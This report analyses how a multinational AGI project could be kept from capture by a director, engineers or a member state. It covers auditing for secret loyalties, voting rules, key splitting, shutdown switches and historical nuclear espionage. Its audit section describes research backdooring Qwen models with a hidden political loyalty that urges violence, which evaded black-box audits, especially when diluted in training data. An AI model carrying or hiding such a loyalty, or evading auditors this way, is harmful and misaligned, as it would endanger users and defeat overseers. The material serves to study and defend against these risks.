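| Between testing and use | Anyone with a record of the tested weights | Weights that no longer match the record |
| When AI helps to train a successor | Staff who read the logs of its work | Work that does not fit the assigned task |
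| Use by governments | Officials who compare it with an independent model | Different advice when the director's interests are at stake |

The first two stages offer the best evidence if people are still doing the work. In 2025 Davidson and his colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because it took so much technical labour. If AI could do that labour, four people might be enough to carry it out.

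The engineers would have a much better chance if they knew how the auditors planned to test the model, since they could train it to pass. Davidson therefore wants to keep the testing team's code away from the people who train the model. Forethought also recommends that different human teams control different stages of development and that several people review every code change.

The record of the weights could be a digital fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. Changing a single number in the file would change the fingerprint. If every member government kept a copy of the fingerprint, the engineers could not swap in another model after the tests without risking discovery. But the fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that was already in the model when the fingerprint was made.

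If each of the six stages independently had an even chance of exposing the plot, it would escape detection about 1.6 per cent of the time. But the checks would not be independent if the director had appointed everyone in charge of them. Governments could prevent this by choosing the auditors themselves and making different countries responsible for different stages.

Davidson also suggests that developers store a copy of each model's weights somewhere they cannot delete it. Auditors could then examine the copy years later with better methods, and a plotter would never know whether the current tests were the last ones. But the copy would give thieves another target, and discovering a plot years later would not help if the coup had already happened.

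### Can auditors find a secret loyalty?

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave small AI models a hidden loyalty and then tested whether auditors could find it. They used three sizes of Qwen, an open-weight model, ranging from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit a particular politician if acted on, the altered models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise, they behaved like ordinary assistants.

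The loyalty worked fairly reliably. The models showed it in about 70 per cent of new test conversations that met the condition, but in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that did not and at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

The auditors could talk to the models but not look inside them. They used five techniques, including asking a model directly about its loyalties, writing the beginning of its answer, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. They used each technique 30 times on each model at each level of prior knowledge.

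| What the auditors knew | How often a technique exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that triggered the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician it served | 0–17%, depending on the technique and model |

Petri, an automated auditing program, ran 20 audits for each model and level. It also found nothing reliable at the first three levels. When it was given both the politician and the condition, the three models showed the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its audits. But the smallest Qwen model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of audits before anyone had altered it, so an auditor relying on Petri might have accused an innocent developer.

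The auditors' success depended on knowing whom to suspect, and a joint project would have a short list of suspects. Auditors could test for loyalty to the director, the senior engineers and each head of government in turn. If each question had a 17 per cent chance of getting a revealing answer, the best result for any technique, 13 independent questions would give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one. But when Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyalty examples into a much larger amount of ordinary training data, no technique exceeded 3 per cent, even when the auditors knew the politician.

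Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had another AI model rate samples of the training conversations for signs of trouble, and it could pick out harmful examples even when they were a small share of the data. It became less precise as that share fell from 12.5 to about 3 per cent. Models trained on these mixtures still showed the loyalty in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of relevant conversations.

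Looking inside the model can also help. Lamerton and Roger describe an earlier experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which some researchers trained models with hidden objectives and others tried to find them. Analysing the models' internal activity could recover the objectives, whereas asking the models directly never worked under realistic conditions. In another experiment, simple measurements of internal activity detected "sleeper agents", models that behave well until they encounter a trigger. Nobody knows whether such measurements would work on a model trained to defeat them.

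These experiments used small models, and the loyalty was cruder than a skilled conspirator would want. They do not show how well a superintelligent system could hide its aims, or how good the auditors' own AI would be by then. Still, they show that a member government should insist on access to the weights and the full training records, because a clean result would be weak evidence if the director only let the government's inspectors chat with the finished model.

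Davidson said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that no outside organisation was then working on certifying models as free of secret loyalties. He expected demand for this certification from governments that wanted to use AI in their armed forces. The interview appears in Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

### What the AI will refuse to do

Developers could train AI systems to refuse to take part in a coup, as human soldiers can. Many developers already write a document, often called a model specification, that sets out how their models should behave, and train the models to follow it. Forethought wants these rules to forbid helping with coups, getting around a project's security, or inserting secret loyalties. It noted in 2025 that developers had not written their existing rules with coups in mind.

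Publishing the rules would let outsiders compare them with what a model does. In a joint project, the members could agree on the text, and a director who wanted an exception would have to ask for it openly.

The rules are difficult to write, though. Lamerton and Roger created secret loyalties to learn how to detect them, and a model that refused all such work would have been useless to them. Forethought suggests allowing work of this kind but recording it for later review, or requiring several people to approve it, with more approvals for larger computing jobs. Plotters could also divide their work into innocent-looking requests. An engineer who asks a model to find weaknesses in a military computer system may want to repair or exploit them.

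An engineer might also avoid the rules by using a version of the model with few safeguards. Developers often keep such versions, and further training can remove safeguards from the others. Forethought would prefer that developers not make unrestricted versions, or at least that they require several people's permission to use one and keep a record of its use.

A broader rule would require AI systems to obey the law. This would stop a robot from following an order it identified as illegal, but the law may not forbid everything that matters. Davidson says he cannot be confident that the American Constitution would prohibit an army of robots loyal to the president. He thinks such an army would violate the Constitution's intent, but its framers did not have robots in mind. Building a secret loyalty into an AI system might not be illegal either.

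Someone also has to decide what an unclear law means. If AI systems followed the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, that person could gain enormous power. If they always obeyed a court, its judges could stage a coup, whereas human officers would probably ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed to run the government. If the systems interpreted the text themselves, someone might find a loophole. Davidson suggests training AI to predict how judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. This standard is vague, but human institutions use similar ones.

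Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, worries that AI might obey the law too strictly, since the United States exists because people broke British law. Davidson agrees this is a real problem. If California tried to secede illegally, an automated army would have to support one side or stay out, and its designers would already have influenced that choice, perhaps without thinking about it.

A joint project would also have to choose whose law to follow. Suppose the treaty forbids the director from giving one government special access to a model, but an emergency law in the country hosting the computers requires the director to do so. An AI trained only to "follow the law" would have no clear answer. The members would need to settle in advance whether the treaty overrides national law, and who decides when they disagree.

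### Rival models and equal access

Davidson thinks two separate developers could provide much of the protection that people hope to get from competition. They would train their models with different methods and staff, and each model would check the other for secret loyalties. An army could use one company's AI to control a robot and let the other company's AI shut the robot down, so plotters would have to compromise both AIs.

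A joint project could copy this arrangement by funding two teams in different countries, with different directors and separate training data. This would be a compromise between MacAskill's single project and Bengio's network of laboratories. Duplicating work might shorten the project's lead over its rivals. The teams would also have to avoid using the same AI system to help with their research, since a shared system could give both models the same loyalty. Forethought similarly argues that buying weapons from several manufacturers gives little protection if they all use AI from one developer.

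Overseers also need AI as good as the director's. Otherwise the director might hide a loyalty in an AI system that the auditors' weaker systems could not find. Forethought recommends sharing the strongest AI research systems with auditors and with employees from several teams. It recommends sharing AI that helps with strategy much more widely, including with legislators from different parties and trusted foreign governments. Hacking systems would go first to people who protect critical computers, and several government bodies would oversee AI that designs weapons.

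As with open weights, an inspector with a copy of the model would still be at a disadvantage to a director with far more chips. Each member of a joint project might therefore need a reserved share of the computers so its own experts could test the best internal model. Members should also know how much computing power every large job uses. If a tenth of the chips were busy for a month and nobody could say why, the director might be training something in secret.

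The director could restrict access on the grounds that more users would mean more opportunities for theft and misuse, and sometimes that would be a good reason. But Forethought strongly advises against giving only one actor access to a dangerous capability. When a capability is too dangerous to share, Forethought wants trusted outsiders to be able to see how those with access use it.

### Employees who can raise the alarm

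An engineer would probably be the first to suspect a plot. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes ways to make sure an engineer's warning reaches someone who can act on it. Her proposals are for an American government project, and she takes no position on whether it should exist.

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased effective compute by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Urgent warnings would go through a system like the one American agencies created in 1959 for critical intelligence. In its first year, that system cut the time this intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

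Any technical employee who feared an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run by contacting a designated colleague. Keeping it stopped for longer would require approval from increasingly senior people, and eventually from a board of technical experts. The board would also have to approve each of these steps by a supermajority:

- starting the main training run
- moving on to the final stages of training
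- using the model inside the project
- giving it access to more data, computers or other systems

Before each vote, the engineers would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe. If they could not, the project would stop there.

The vote on internal use would matter most in the case of the director and three engineers, because a secretly loyal model could start influencing its successors as soon as the project used it for research. But Hastings-Woodhouse designed these measures mainly to stop AI from escaping human control. She suggests the board might tolerate a higher risk of concentrated power than of irreversible loss of control. Davidson and his colleagues would probably object, since they think the leaders of an AI-enabled coup might be able to stay in power indefinitely.

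Her system would also work badly if the project's leaders were the plotters, because the warnings would go to them and a request to stop training would pass through a single colleague whom the director might have chosen. A joint project could send every serious warning to all member governments at once and let an employee choose among contacts from different countries.

For less urgent disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a procedure like the one at the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A three-person panel, ideally outside the employee's chain of command, would consider the objection. Someone else could present it so that the employee remained anonymous, and the employee could appeal. She notes that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels.

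American law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An engineer who notices strange training data may not be able to prove a danger that specific. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting people who reasonably believe that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

Staff of an international project might have even less protection. If a Japanese engineer worked for a treaty organisation in an American data centre, it might be unclear which country's law protected her. Telling her own government about a suspicious model might also break the project's secrecy rules. The treaty would have to give her the right to report to any member government.

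None of this helps if AI has replaced the people who might speak out. Forethought suggests having AI systems alert several independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. This could be a powerful safeguard if the system is honest, because the plotters would need its help and could not be sure it would stay silent. But a system secretly loyal to the plotters would not send the alert.

### How likely is a takeover?

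Davidson told Filan that he put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up". He thought a coup would require a couple of steps, each less than 50 per cent likely. Two steps at 40 per cent each would give 16 per cent. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because a president and a company could each attempt a coup.

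In the Cognitive Revolution transcript he again puts the risk at about 10 per cent, this time over the next 30 years, compared with perhaps 2 per cent if AI played no part. He would not give a figure for the next five years. These are one researcher's guesses about a country with private AI companies, and they include takeovers by presidents, so they don't measure the risk that the staff of a joint project would seize power.

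Davidson himself gives several reasons why a plot might fail. A hidden loyalty could be discovered years later, through a new test or an old record that the plotters forgot to delete. For most of an intelligence explosion, an executive might therefore consider the risk of being caught too high. A president faces less of this risk, because he can openly claim that military AI ought to obey him. The director of an international project could not make that claim and would have to rely on secrecy, which makes such a project safer than a national one in this respect.

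The loyalty would also have to carry over from the laboratory's model to the systems an army uses. A general-purpose model would probably not control every drone itself, but it might help to design hundreds of specialised systems. The plotters would need to keep a way to control all of them while military contractors and security officers looked for faults. Davidson says this might be impossible.

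Filan adds that anyone who created a secretly loyal AI should wonder whether it was secretly loyal to someone else, or had aims of its own. Davidson replies that the plotters might have tests the AI had never learned to pass, and that companies may release powerful systems despite such doubts. But he concedes that plotters would want to spread the AI through the armed forces unusually fast, so fear of losing control of it could deter them.

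Davidson thinks governments may introduce effective checks before secret loyalties become practical. Many potential plotters may be opportunists who would exploit a missing safeguard but never try to remove one. But AI could gain several dangerous abilities in a short period if it began to automate AI research, and a war could persuade governments to skip their tests.

A joint project would at least have inspectors and rules in place before the emergency. But its members might spend weeks arguing over whether the evidence against the director was good enough. Under MacAskill's plan, enforcing the rules would require the larger majority reserved for major decisions. That requirement is sensible when the members are deciding whether to punish a country, but dangerous when they need to stop a suspicious training run. Any two or three members should be able to suspend the run for a few days while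 their own experts examine the model, and restarting it should require a larger majority.

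## Could one member state take control?

A government could take over a joint project openly, by outvoting the other members, sending police into the data centres on its territory, or passing a law that everyone working there has to obey. Forethought argues that giving several governments some control reduces the risk of autocracy considerably, because the others can oppose one that becomes more authoritarian. This protection depends on what the others have the power to block and whether they are willing to use that power.

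### Nine leaders and one majority

Suppose again that the leader of each founding country independently has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to become a dictator. The chance that exactly *k* of the nine do is

C(9, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* leaders from nine. Under MacAskill's plan, a major decision needs the consent of six founders. Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine would-be dictators gives about 0.006 per cent, or one in 15,600. If a single country were in charge, the risk would be 10 per cent, more than 1,500 times as high.

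The lower risk applies only to major decisions. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could decide everything else alone, so the risk on routine matters is still 10 per cent.

The draft treaty would treat many decisions as routine. Its list of major decisions leaves out choosing the director, appointing auditors and dividing computing time. It also leaves out using a model inside the project, unless the members count this as deployment. A president with authoritarian aims could therefore install loyal managers and use the newest model for his own purposes without needing any ally's vote. Adding these decisions to the list would close this gap, but it would sacrifice some of the speed that is supposed to attract Washington.

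The same assumptions give a 61 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁹) that at least one of the nine leaders wants to be a dictator. A coalition of this size would probably contain such a leader at some point, so it needs a way to deal with one. The other members could outvote him if he governed New Zealand, but not if he governed the United States.

### Two-thirds of which votes?

Nothing could pass without American consent, because the other members would have at most 48 per cent of the votes between them. This is a serious problem if the United States breaks the treaty, because enforcement counts as a major decision and the United States could block its own punishment. In 1946 Baruch insisted that no great power should be able to do this. Barring members from voting on their own violations would help, though the American government might refuse to sign a treaty with such a clause.

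How much the United States could do alone depends on how the members count votes. Forethought's draft treaty does not specify whether the non-voting shares open to companies and individuals count towards the total. If they do not, the US percentage of that total is higher.

| Whose shares count | Total | American votes |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, the tenth reserved for countries in good standing, and the 23 per cent on sale | 100 | 52% |
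| Founders and the reserved tenth | 77 | 67.5% |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% |

In the second and third rows, the United States alone would have more than two-thirds (66.7 per cent) of the votes. The third row might describe the project's first day, before it had sold any shares to newcomers. The American percentage would fall below two-thirds only if the voting total rose above 78 points. Other countries would have to buy more than one of the 23 points on sale, or more than 11 if the reserved tenth carried no votes.

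In those cases the only remaining restraint is the rule that six of the nine founders must agree. The United States would need the support of five of the other eight. Four of those are its Five Eyes partners, so if they all agreed, it would need only one of Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

MacAskill's draft treaty lacks this founders' rule. Under the draft, an American government with 52 of 77 points could alone choose the developer, release the weights and decide who had broken the rules. It could also amend the treaty to give itself a larger share. The omission is probably a slip, since MacAskill writes that his voting rules put meaningful constraints on American power, and he expects many of his specifics to be wrong. But members would be bound by the treaty's wording, so it should include the founders' rule and count every share in the total, including unsold shares and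 those held by companies.

If every share did count, the United States would need another 14.7 points for a major decision. The other eight founders together have 15, so it would need all eight to agree or later members to make up the difference. If China bought 15 points, for example, it could reach two-thirds with the United States, and only the founders' rule would protect the other democracies from a deal between them.

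The plan also gives a board seat only to countries that contribute more than 1 per cent of the investment. It does not specify how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15 per cent. If they divided it by the size of their economies, New Zealand, one of the eight, would almost certainly contribute too little to get a seat.

### When democracies decline together

The figure of 0.006 per cent also depends on the assumption that what happens in one country has no effect on the others. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-ten chance of a bad period, perhaps a depression or a war, in which each leader has a 50 per cent chance of having authoritarian aims. At other times the chance is about 5.6 per cent. The overall chance for any one leader is still 10 per cent, but the chance that six or more of the nine have such aims rises to about 2.5 per cent, roughly 400 times the earlier figure.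 The coalition would still be safer than one country acting alone, but by a factor of four instead of 1,500.

Democratic decline seems to come in waves. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg rates every country's democracy each year, using judgements from thousands of scholars and other experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. The report counts a country only if that country's score for electoral democracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, has fallen by more than 0.1 over several years.

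The institute calls a country an electoral democracy if it has free and fair elections and enough freedom of speech and association to make them meaningful. In a liberal democracy, courts and the legislature also restrain the government, and the law protects everyone's civil liberties equally. The institute rates the nine proposed founders as follows.

| Founder | Rating for 2025 | Recent direction |
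|---|---|---|
| Australia, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand | Liberal democracy | No substantial change under way |
| South Korea | Liberal democracy | Earlier decline has ended |
| Canada | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | No substantial change under way |
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Declining from its 2020 level |
| United States | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Declining from its 2023 level |

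Britain's decline has mostly been in freedom of expression and the media. The American decline is much larger. On V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, which also runs from 0 to 1, the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. In 2025 it dropped from 20th to 51st among 179 countries. Nord and colleagues found the steepest fall in Congress's ability to restrain the president, from 0.86 to 0.61. The score for the courts fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. Belfield and Aschenbrenner both count on Congress and the courts to restrain an American AI project.

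These numbers summarise expert opinion, and experts can share a bias. *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow* (Stelter, 2026) reports that right-wing critics call the institute "Soros-funded" because a foundation that George Soros set up is one of its many funders, which also include the European Commission and the World Bank. The institute's report describes American elections as free and fair. The institute updates its election ratings only in election years, so the score for 2025 reflects the 2024 vote. The report came out in March 2026, too early to cover that November's congressional elections.

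Nobody can convert such a score into the probability that a president wants to be a dictator. But the ratings are evidence against two assumptions in the simple calculation. They suggest that the risk differs between member countries, and the country that would have most of the votes is the one whose score has fallen furthest.

Of the 44 declining countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those (54 per cent) are now autocracies. Countries leave the list when they recover, as South Korea did, or when their decline ends in a stable autocracy, so the 54 per cent figure is not a declining democracy's chance of collapse. None of the 15 is a proposed founder. South Korea is an encouraging case because President Yoon Suk Yeol tried to impose martial law in December 2024 and failed.

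The calculation has another weakness that might matter more than bad luck or shared crises. It assumes that a leader who does not want to be a dictator will vote against one. An allied prime minister might have no such ambitions and still consent to a dangerous American proposal, because American troops defend her country or because Washington has threatened its exports. The founders' rule depends on allies being willing to refuse, and a small country that relies on the United States for its defence may refuse very little.

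### What the European Union did about Hungary

The European Union (EU) has had a member that stopped being a democracy. Hungary was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán returned to power in 2010. Nord and colleagues classify it as an electoral autocracy from 2018, meaning it still held multiparty elections but lacked the freedoms that make them fair. Hungary kept voting on EU laws for as long as Orbán remained in office.

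Under Article 7 of the EU's treaties, the other members can suspend a country's votes. The EU opened this procedure against Hungary (Pala 2026, *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress*). But before any suspension, every other government has to agree that the country has seriously and persistently violated the Union's values, so a single friendly government can block it.

Withholding money was easier. In 2022 the EU suspended 6.3 billion euros of development funds for Hungary because of corruption and rigged public contracts, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*. It froze other payments too. A year later, the European Commission decided that Orbán's government had reformed enough to receive about 12.1 billion dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *European Union unlocks billions in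 funding for Hungary after rapid reforms* (2026). Orbán stayed in power for more than two years after that.

Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán in April 2026. His successor, Péter Magyar, had campaigned on a promise to get the frozen EU money released, and his party won enough seats to change the country's institutions quickly. The European Commission set more than a hundred conditions for full payment. In October, the member governments ended the 2022 funding curbs and released 4.2 billion euros, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026).

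Pressure from other countries did some good, because it gave the opposition a popular promise to make. But the freeze came in 2022, twelve years after Orbán returned to power, and he didn't lose an election for another four. The members of an AGI project might not have sixteen years to act. According to Nord and colleagues, the United States' score for liberal democracy fell as much in one year as Hungary's did in more than four years under Orbán.

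Hungary was also a small country that received money from the other members. In MacAskill's project, the United States would be the largest contributor, and it could probably replace the other founders' 15 per cent if they stopped paying. His draft treaty has no procedure for suspending a founder that ceases to be a democracy. The founders could add one that avoids the weakness of Article 7 by letting six of the other eight suspend a member's votes. The procedure would have to work within days, and it would do nothing about data centres on the suspended country's soil.

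### What Washington did in 2026

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched its best models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department issued an order that took them offline. On paper, the order applied only to foreign nationals. According to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the government acted after security researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use the model to find weaknesses in software. The ban lasted several weeks. Afterwards, Fable 5 became widely available, but Mythos 5 returned only for organisations in the United States that the government had approved.

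Britain then struggled to get access to American models for its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them for dangerous abilities, usually before release. The institute's director told Parliament that Anthropic had said, when it released Mythos 5.1 in September, that nobody outside the United States had access to the model. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their next models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official defended the request to Politico by saying "they're American companies", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

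Britain regained early access in October. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles for some of the conversations that made it possible, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The institute was soon testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

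Neither restriction was a seizure of power. The government had a plausible security reason in June, and the institute was able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Britain's access to American models rested on voluntary agreements with the companies, so Washington broke no treaty. A supporter of a joint project could fairly conclude that Britain needs votes and legal rights, because access that depends on goodwill can be lost within a month.

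Still, the two cases suggest how a host state might take control of a joint project without using soldiers. An order against foreign nationals at the project's American data centres would shut out Canadian auditors and Japanese engineers while their American colleagues kept working. One government department could issue it long before the members had arranged a vote. MacAskill's list of major decisions does not include limiting who may use an existing model, so Washington could defend the order under the project's rules. To prevent this, the treaty would need to override national export controls and guarantee the other members' staff access at all times. Even then, the other members would be relying on American courts to enforce the treaty against the American government.

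### Splitting the key

Because laws and votes can fail in this way, Forethought's plan adds technical safeguards. The project would, if feasible, encrypt the model weights so that nobody could read them unless six of the nine founders agreed. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979.

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The line *y* = 7 + 3*x* crosses the vertical axis at 7, and its slope, 3, is chosen at random. The first person gets the point (1, 10) on this line, the second gets (2, 13) and the third gets (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One person alone cannot, because a line through a single point can have any slope and so can cross the axis anywhere.

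To require six people instead of two, use a curve with more terms:

*y* = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *s* is the secret, and a computer picks the other five numbers at random. This is a polynomial of degree 5. It takes *k* points to determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, so any six of the nine founders could combine their points and calculate *s*. Five founders would learn nothing about *s*, because for every possible value of *s*, exactly one such polynomial passes through their five points, and they have no reason to prefer one value to another. Real systems use only the remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes all possible secrets equally likely. A faster computer would not help the five, because their points do not contain the information they need.

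Each share in Shamir's method is as long as the secret, so the founders would encrypt the large weights file with a short, ordinary key and split only the key.

This arrangement has advantages over the voting rules. Every founder's share counts equally, so the United States would have one-ninth of the power to unlock the model instead of 52 per cent. If three founders lost their shares or refused to cooperate, the rest could still use the model. The eight allies could unlock a copy without the United States if they had the encrypted file and enough chips to run it. A thief or a hostile government would have to obtain six shares from six countries. That might be easier than it sounds if the allies' security services trusted the American ones, but it would be much harder than stealing a single password.

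However, chips need a model's unencrypted weights to run it, and they change those weights continually during training. Once six founders had unlocked a model for everyday use, its unencrypted weights would be in the memory of thousands of chips, half of them in the United States. A government planning a seizure could wait until then and have its engineers copy the weights from the running machines, without needing the allies' shares of the key.

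Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the processor, for software that the owner has approved. This would make copying harder. But the host government would hold the chips for as long as it liked, and American companies design most of them. Cryptographers can also compute with numbers that stay divided among several parties throughout, but these methods are far too slow for the largest models.

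Key splitting therefore works best for models in storage, such as older versions and models that members consider too dangerous to use. A host government that seized one of these models would have only a file it could not read. Split keys protect a model least while it is being trained or run, and the project's most valuable model would usually be in one of those states.

### Shutdown switches

A switch that cuts power to the computers could make up for part of this weakness, because a chip's working memory loses its contents without power. If the allies shut down an American data centre before anyone copied the weights, the government that seized it would have only encrypted files and would need five other founders to unlock them. The switch and the split key would work much better together than separately, but the allies would have to notice the takeover and react in time.

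If the switches shut down a data centre only on receiving a command from abroad, the host could cut the cables and carry on using it. Bostrom's system avoids this by requiring regular signed messages to keep the data centre running, so cutting the cables would shut it down.

The founders would also have to decide how many of the nine leaders it takes to shut down the computers. If one were enough, any leader could blackmail the rest, and at least one of the nine would probably be untrustworthy. If six were needed, the United States could prevent a shutdown by persuading three allies not to act. Requiring three would be a reasonable compromise. The chance of three or more leaders being untrustworthy is about 5 per cent, again assuming independence, and the United States would have to persuade six of its eight allies not to act.

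Even a well-designed switch might only delay a government that had seized the building. Engineers with unlimited access could eventually replace the parts that check for messages. The switch would also have no effect on chips outside the project. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a government with a copy of the weights could run the model in commercial data centres within its borders.

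Allied leaders might also hesitate to use the switch. By the time the project had created AGI, their hospitals, banks and armed forces could depend on it, and a shutdown would hurt their citizens immediately. If they could not tell a takeover from a dispute about export rules, they would probably wait. The threat to use the switch is more credible during training, when few people depend on the model and a shutdown would leave the host with an unfinished model.

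### Data centres in several countries

MacAskill's plan spreads data centres among the founding countries, for much the same reason that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report would have spread nuclear plants. But it puts half of the computing power in the United States. He thinks this is necessary to win American consent, and he expects electricity to be cheaper and expansion easier there than in most other founding countries.

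If the United States seized its half of the project's computing power, the eight allies would still have the other half. If they had divided it equally, each would control about 6 per cent of the total, so they could match the United States only by acting together. But the draft treaty would also allow the project to put the whole non-American half in one country. To use the model, the allies would need their own encrypted copy of the weights, agreement among six of the eight to unlock that copy, and people who knew how to run the model. The United States could also add the chips of its private companies, which own most of the world's supply.

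A smaller American share would strengthen the balance, as would requiring every site to keep a current encrypted copy of the model and be able to operate without the others. A single stolen copy should be useless to a thief, just as one part of a split key is. Data centres in several countries would also help the allies after the host had copied the weights, which split keys would not. The allies could not take the model back, but they could run it themselves, so the host would not be the only government that had it.

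If one member seized control of the project, countries outside the coalition could do less to stop it than if the United States had built AGI alone. Forethought notes that other governments might force a single leading country to share its model weights by threatening war or cutting off the parts needed to make chips. It thinks this would be less likely to work against a coalition, which would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer rivals outside. Those are advantages as long as the members share control, but after a takeover, the countries best placed to resist would be the other members. If the United States took over, the Netherlands could stop selling chip-making machines to American customers the same day, but the chips already in American data centres would keep working for years.

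## Could it keep the technology from thieves and independent builders?

Votes, split keys and shutdown switches restrain the members of a joint project, but they don't stop a spy from copying the model or a rival from building a similar one. Spies stole important secrets from two nuclear programmes shared by several countries, and in both cases the partnership was only partly to blame.

### The physicist from the British mission

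Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941 the physicist Rudolf Peierls recruited him for Britain's atomic bomb research. The security service MI5 had concerns about Fuchs, but officials cleared him after Peierls vouched for him, according to Kassimeris and Price's *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (2023). Late that year Fuchs offered his services to Soviet intelligence.

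Britain later sent scientists to join the Manhattan Project, and in 1944 Fuchs moved with some of them to its design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. He gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the plutonium bomb with its main dimensions. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, had virtually the same design as the one the Americans tested four years earlier, according to *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history. The history estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union at least 12 to 18 months.

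British membership made this leak worse. Fuchs was one of the Soviet Union's most valuable sources, and he reached Los Alamos because Britain had decided to trust him. An ally's request could also persuade the Americans to make exceptions to their security rules. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality, but General Groves, who ran the project, admitted him after the head of the British mission intervened and Groves interviewed him, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Rotblat was not a spy.

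But an all-American project would have leaked too. Two Americans, the physicist Theodore Hall and the army machinist David Greenglass, were spying at Los Alamos at the same time as Fuchs, and none of the three knew about the others. Hall described implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium until it explodes, to the Soviets, though in less detail than Fuchs did. Klehr and Haynes recount in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* that American investigators also identified Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, as a Soviet spy. The Department of Energy's historians think it highly unlikely that anyone could have kept Soviet spies out, given how many Americans sympathised with communism.

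Without the British mission, then, Moscow would probably have learned the main ideas but fewer of the details. The effect on the date of its first bomb is harder to judge. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* argues that the Soviet Union would have built one anyway, but later and at greater cost. Soviet leaders used the stolen information largely to check their own scientists' work, and the supply of uranium limited how fast they could proceed.

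Spying also damaged the partnership between the United States and Britain. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, just as the two countries were planning to work together more closely on atomic energy, and the plans collapsed. Britain introduced much more intrusive vetting, partly to win back American trust. A spy in a joint AI project could do similar damage, since one member's security failure would give the others a reason to withhold what they know.

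### The translator at a Dutch contractor

In 1971 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded URENCO to develop gas centrifuges together (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). These machines spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the form of uranium used in reactors and bombs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for FDO, a Dutch engineering firm under contract to URENCO.

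Khan's clearance covered only documents marked "restricted". Because of a misunderstanding, his employers gave him secret ones, according to *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), a summary of records on the case. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that URENCO planned to produce in the Netherlands. After concerns about him emerged in 1975, he returned to Pakistan, where he led the work on enriching uranium for a bomb.

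Centrifuge technology, parts and expertise later went from Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Dutch research centre Laka blames security problems at URENCO and help from Khan's former teachers and colleagues, some of whom did not realise what they were helping with. A Dutch court convicted Khan of the theft, but the verdict was later overturned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*.

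The partnership gave a Dutch contractor access to a German design, so a lapse in the Netherlands exposed German secrets. But much of what Pakistan obtained was Dutch. According to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, the trade newsletter Nuclear Fuel lists three designs that Khan supposedly took, the CNOR, the SNOR and the G-2. Only the G-2 was German. Know-how from a later Dutch programme also reached Pakistan. A Dutch-only project with the same contractor would have lost most of this too.

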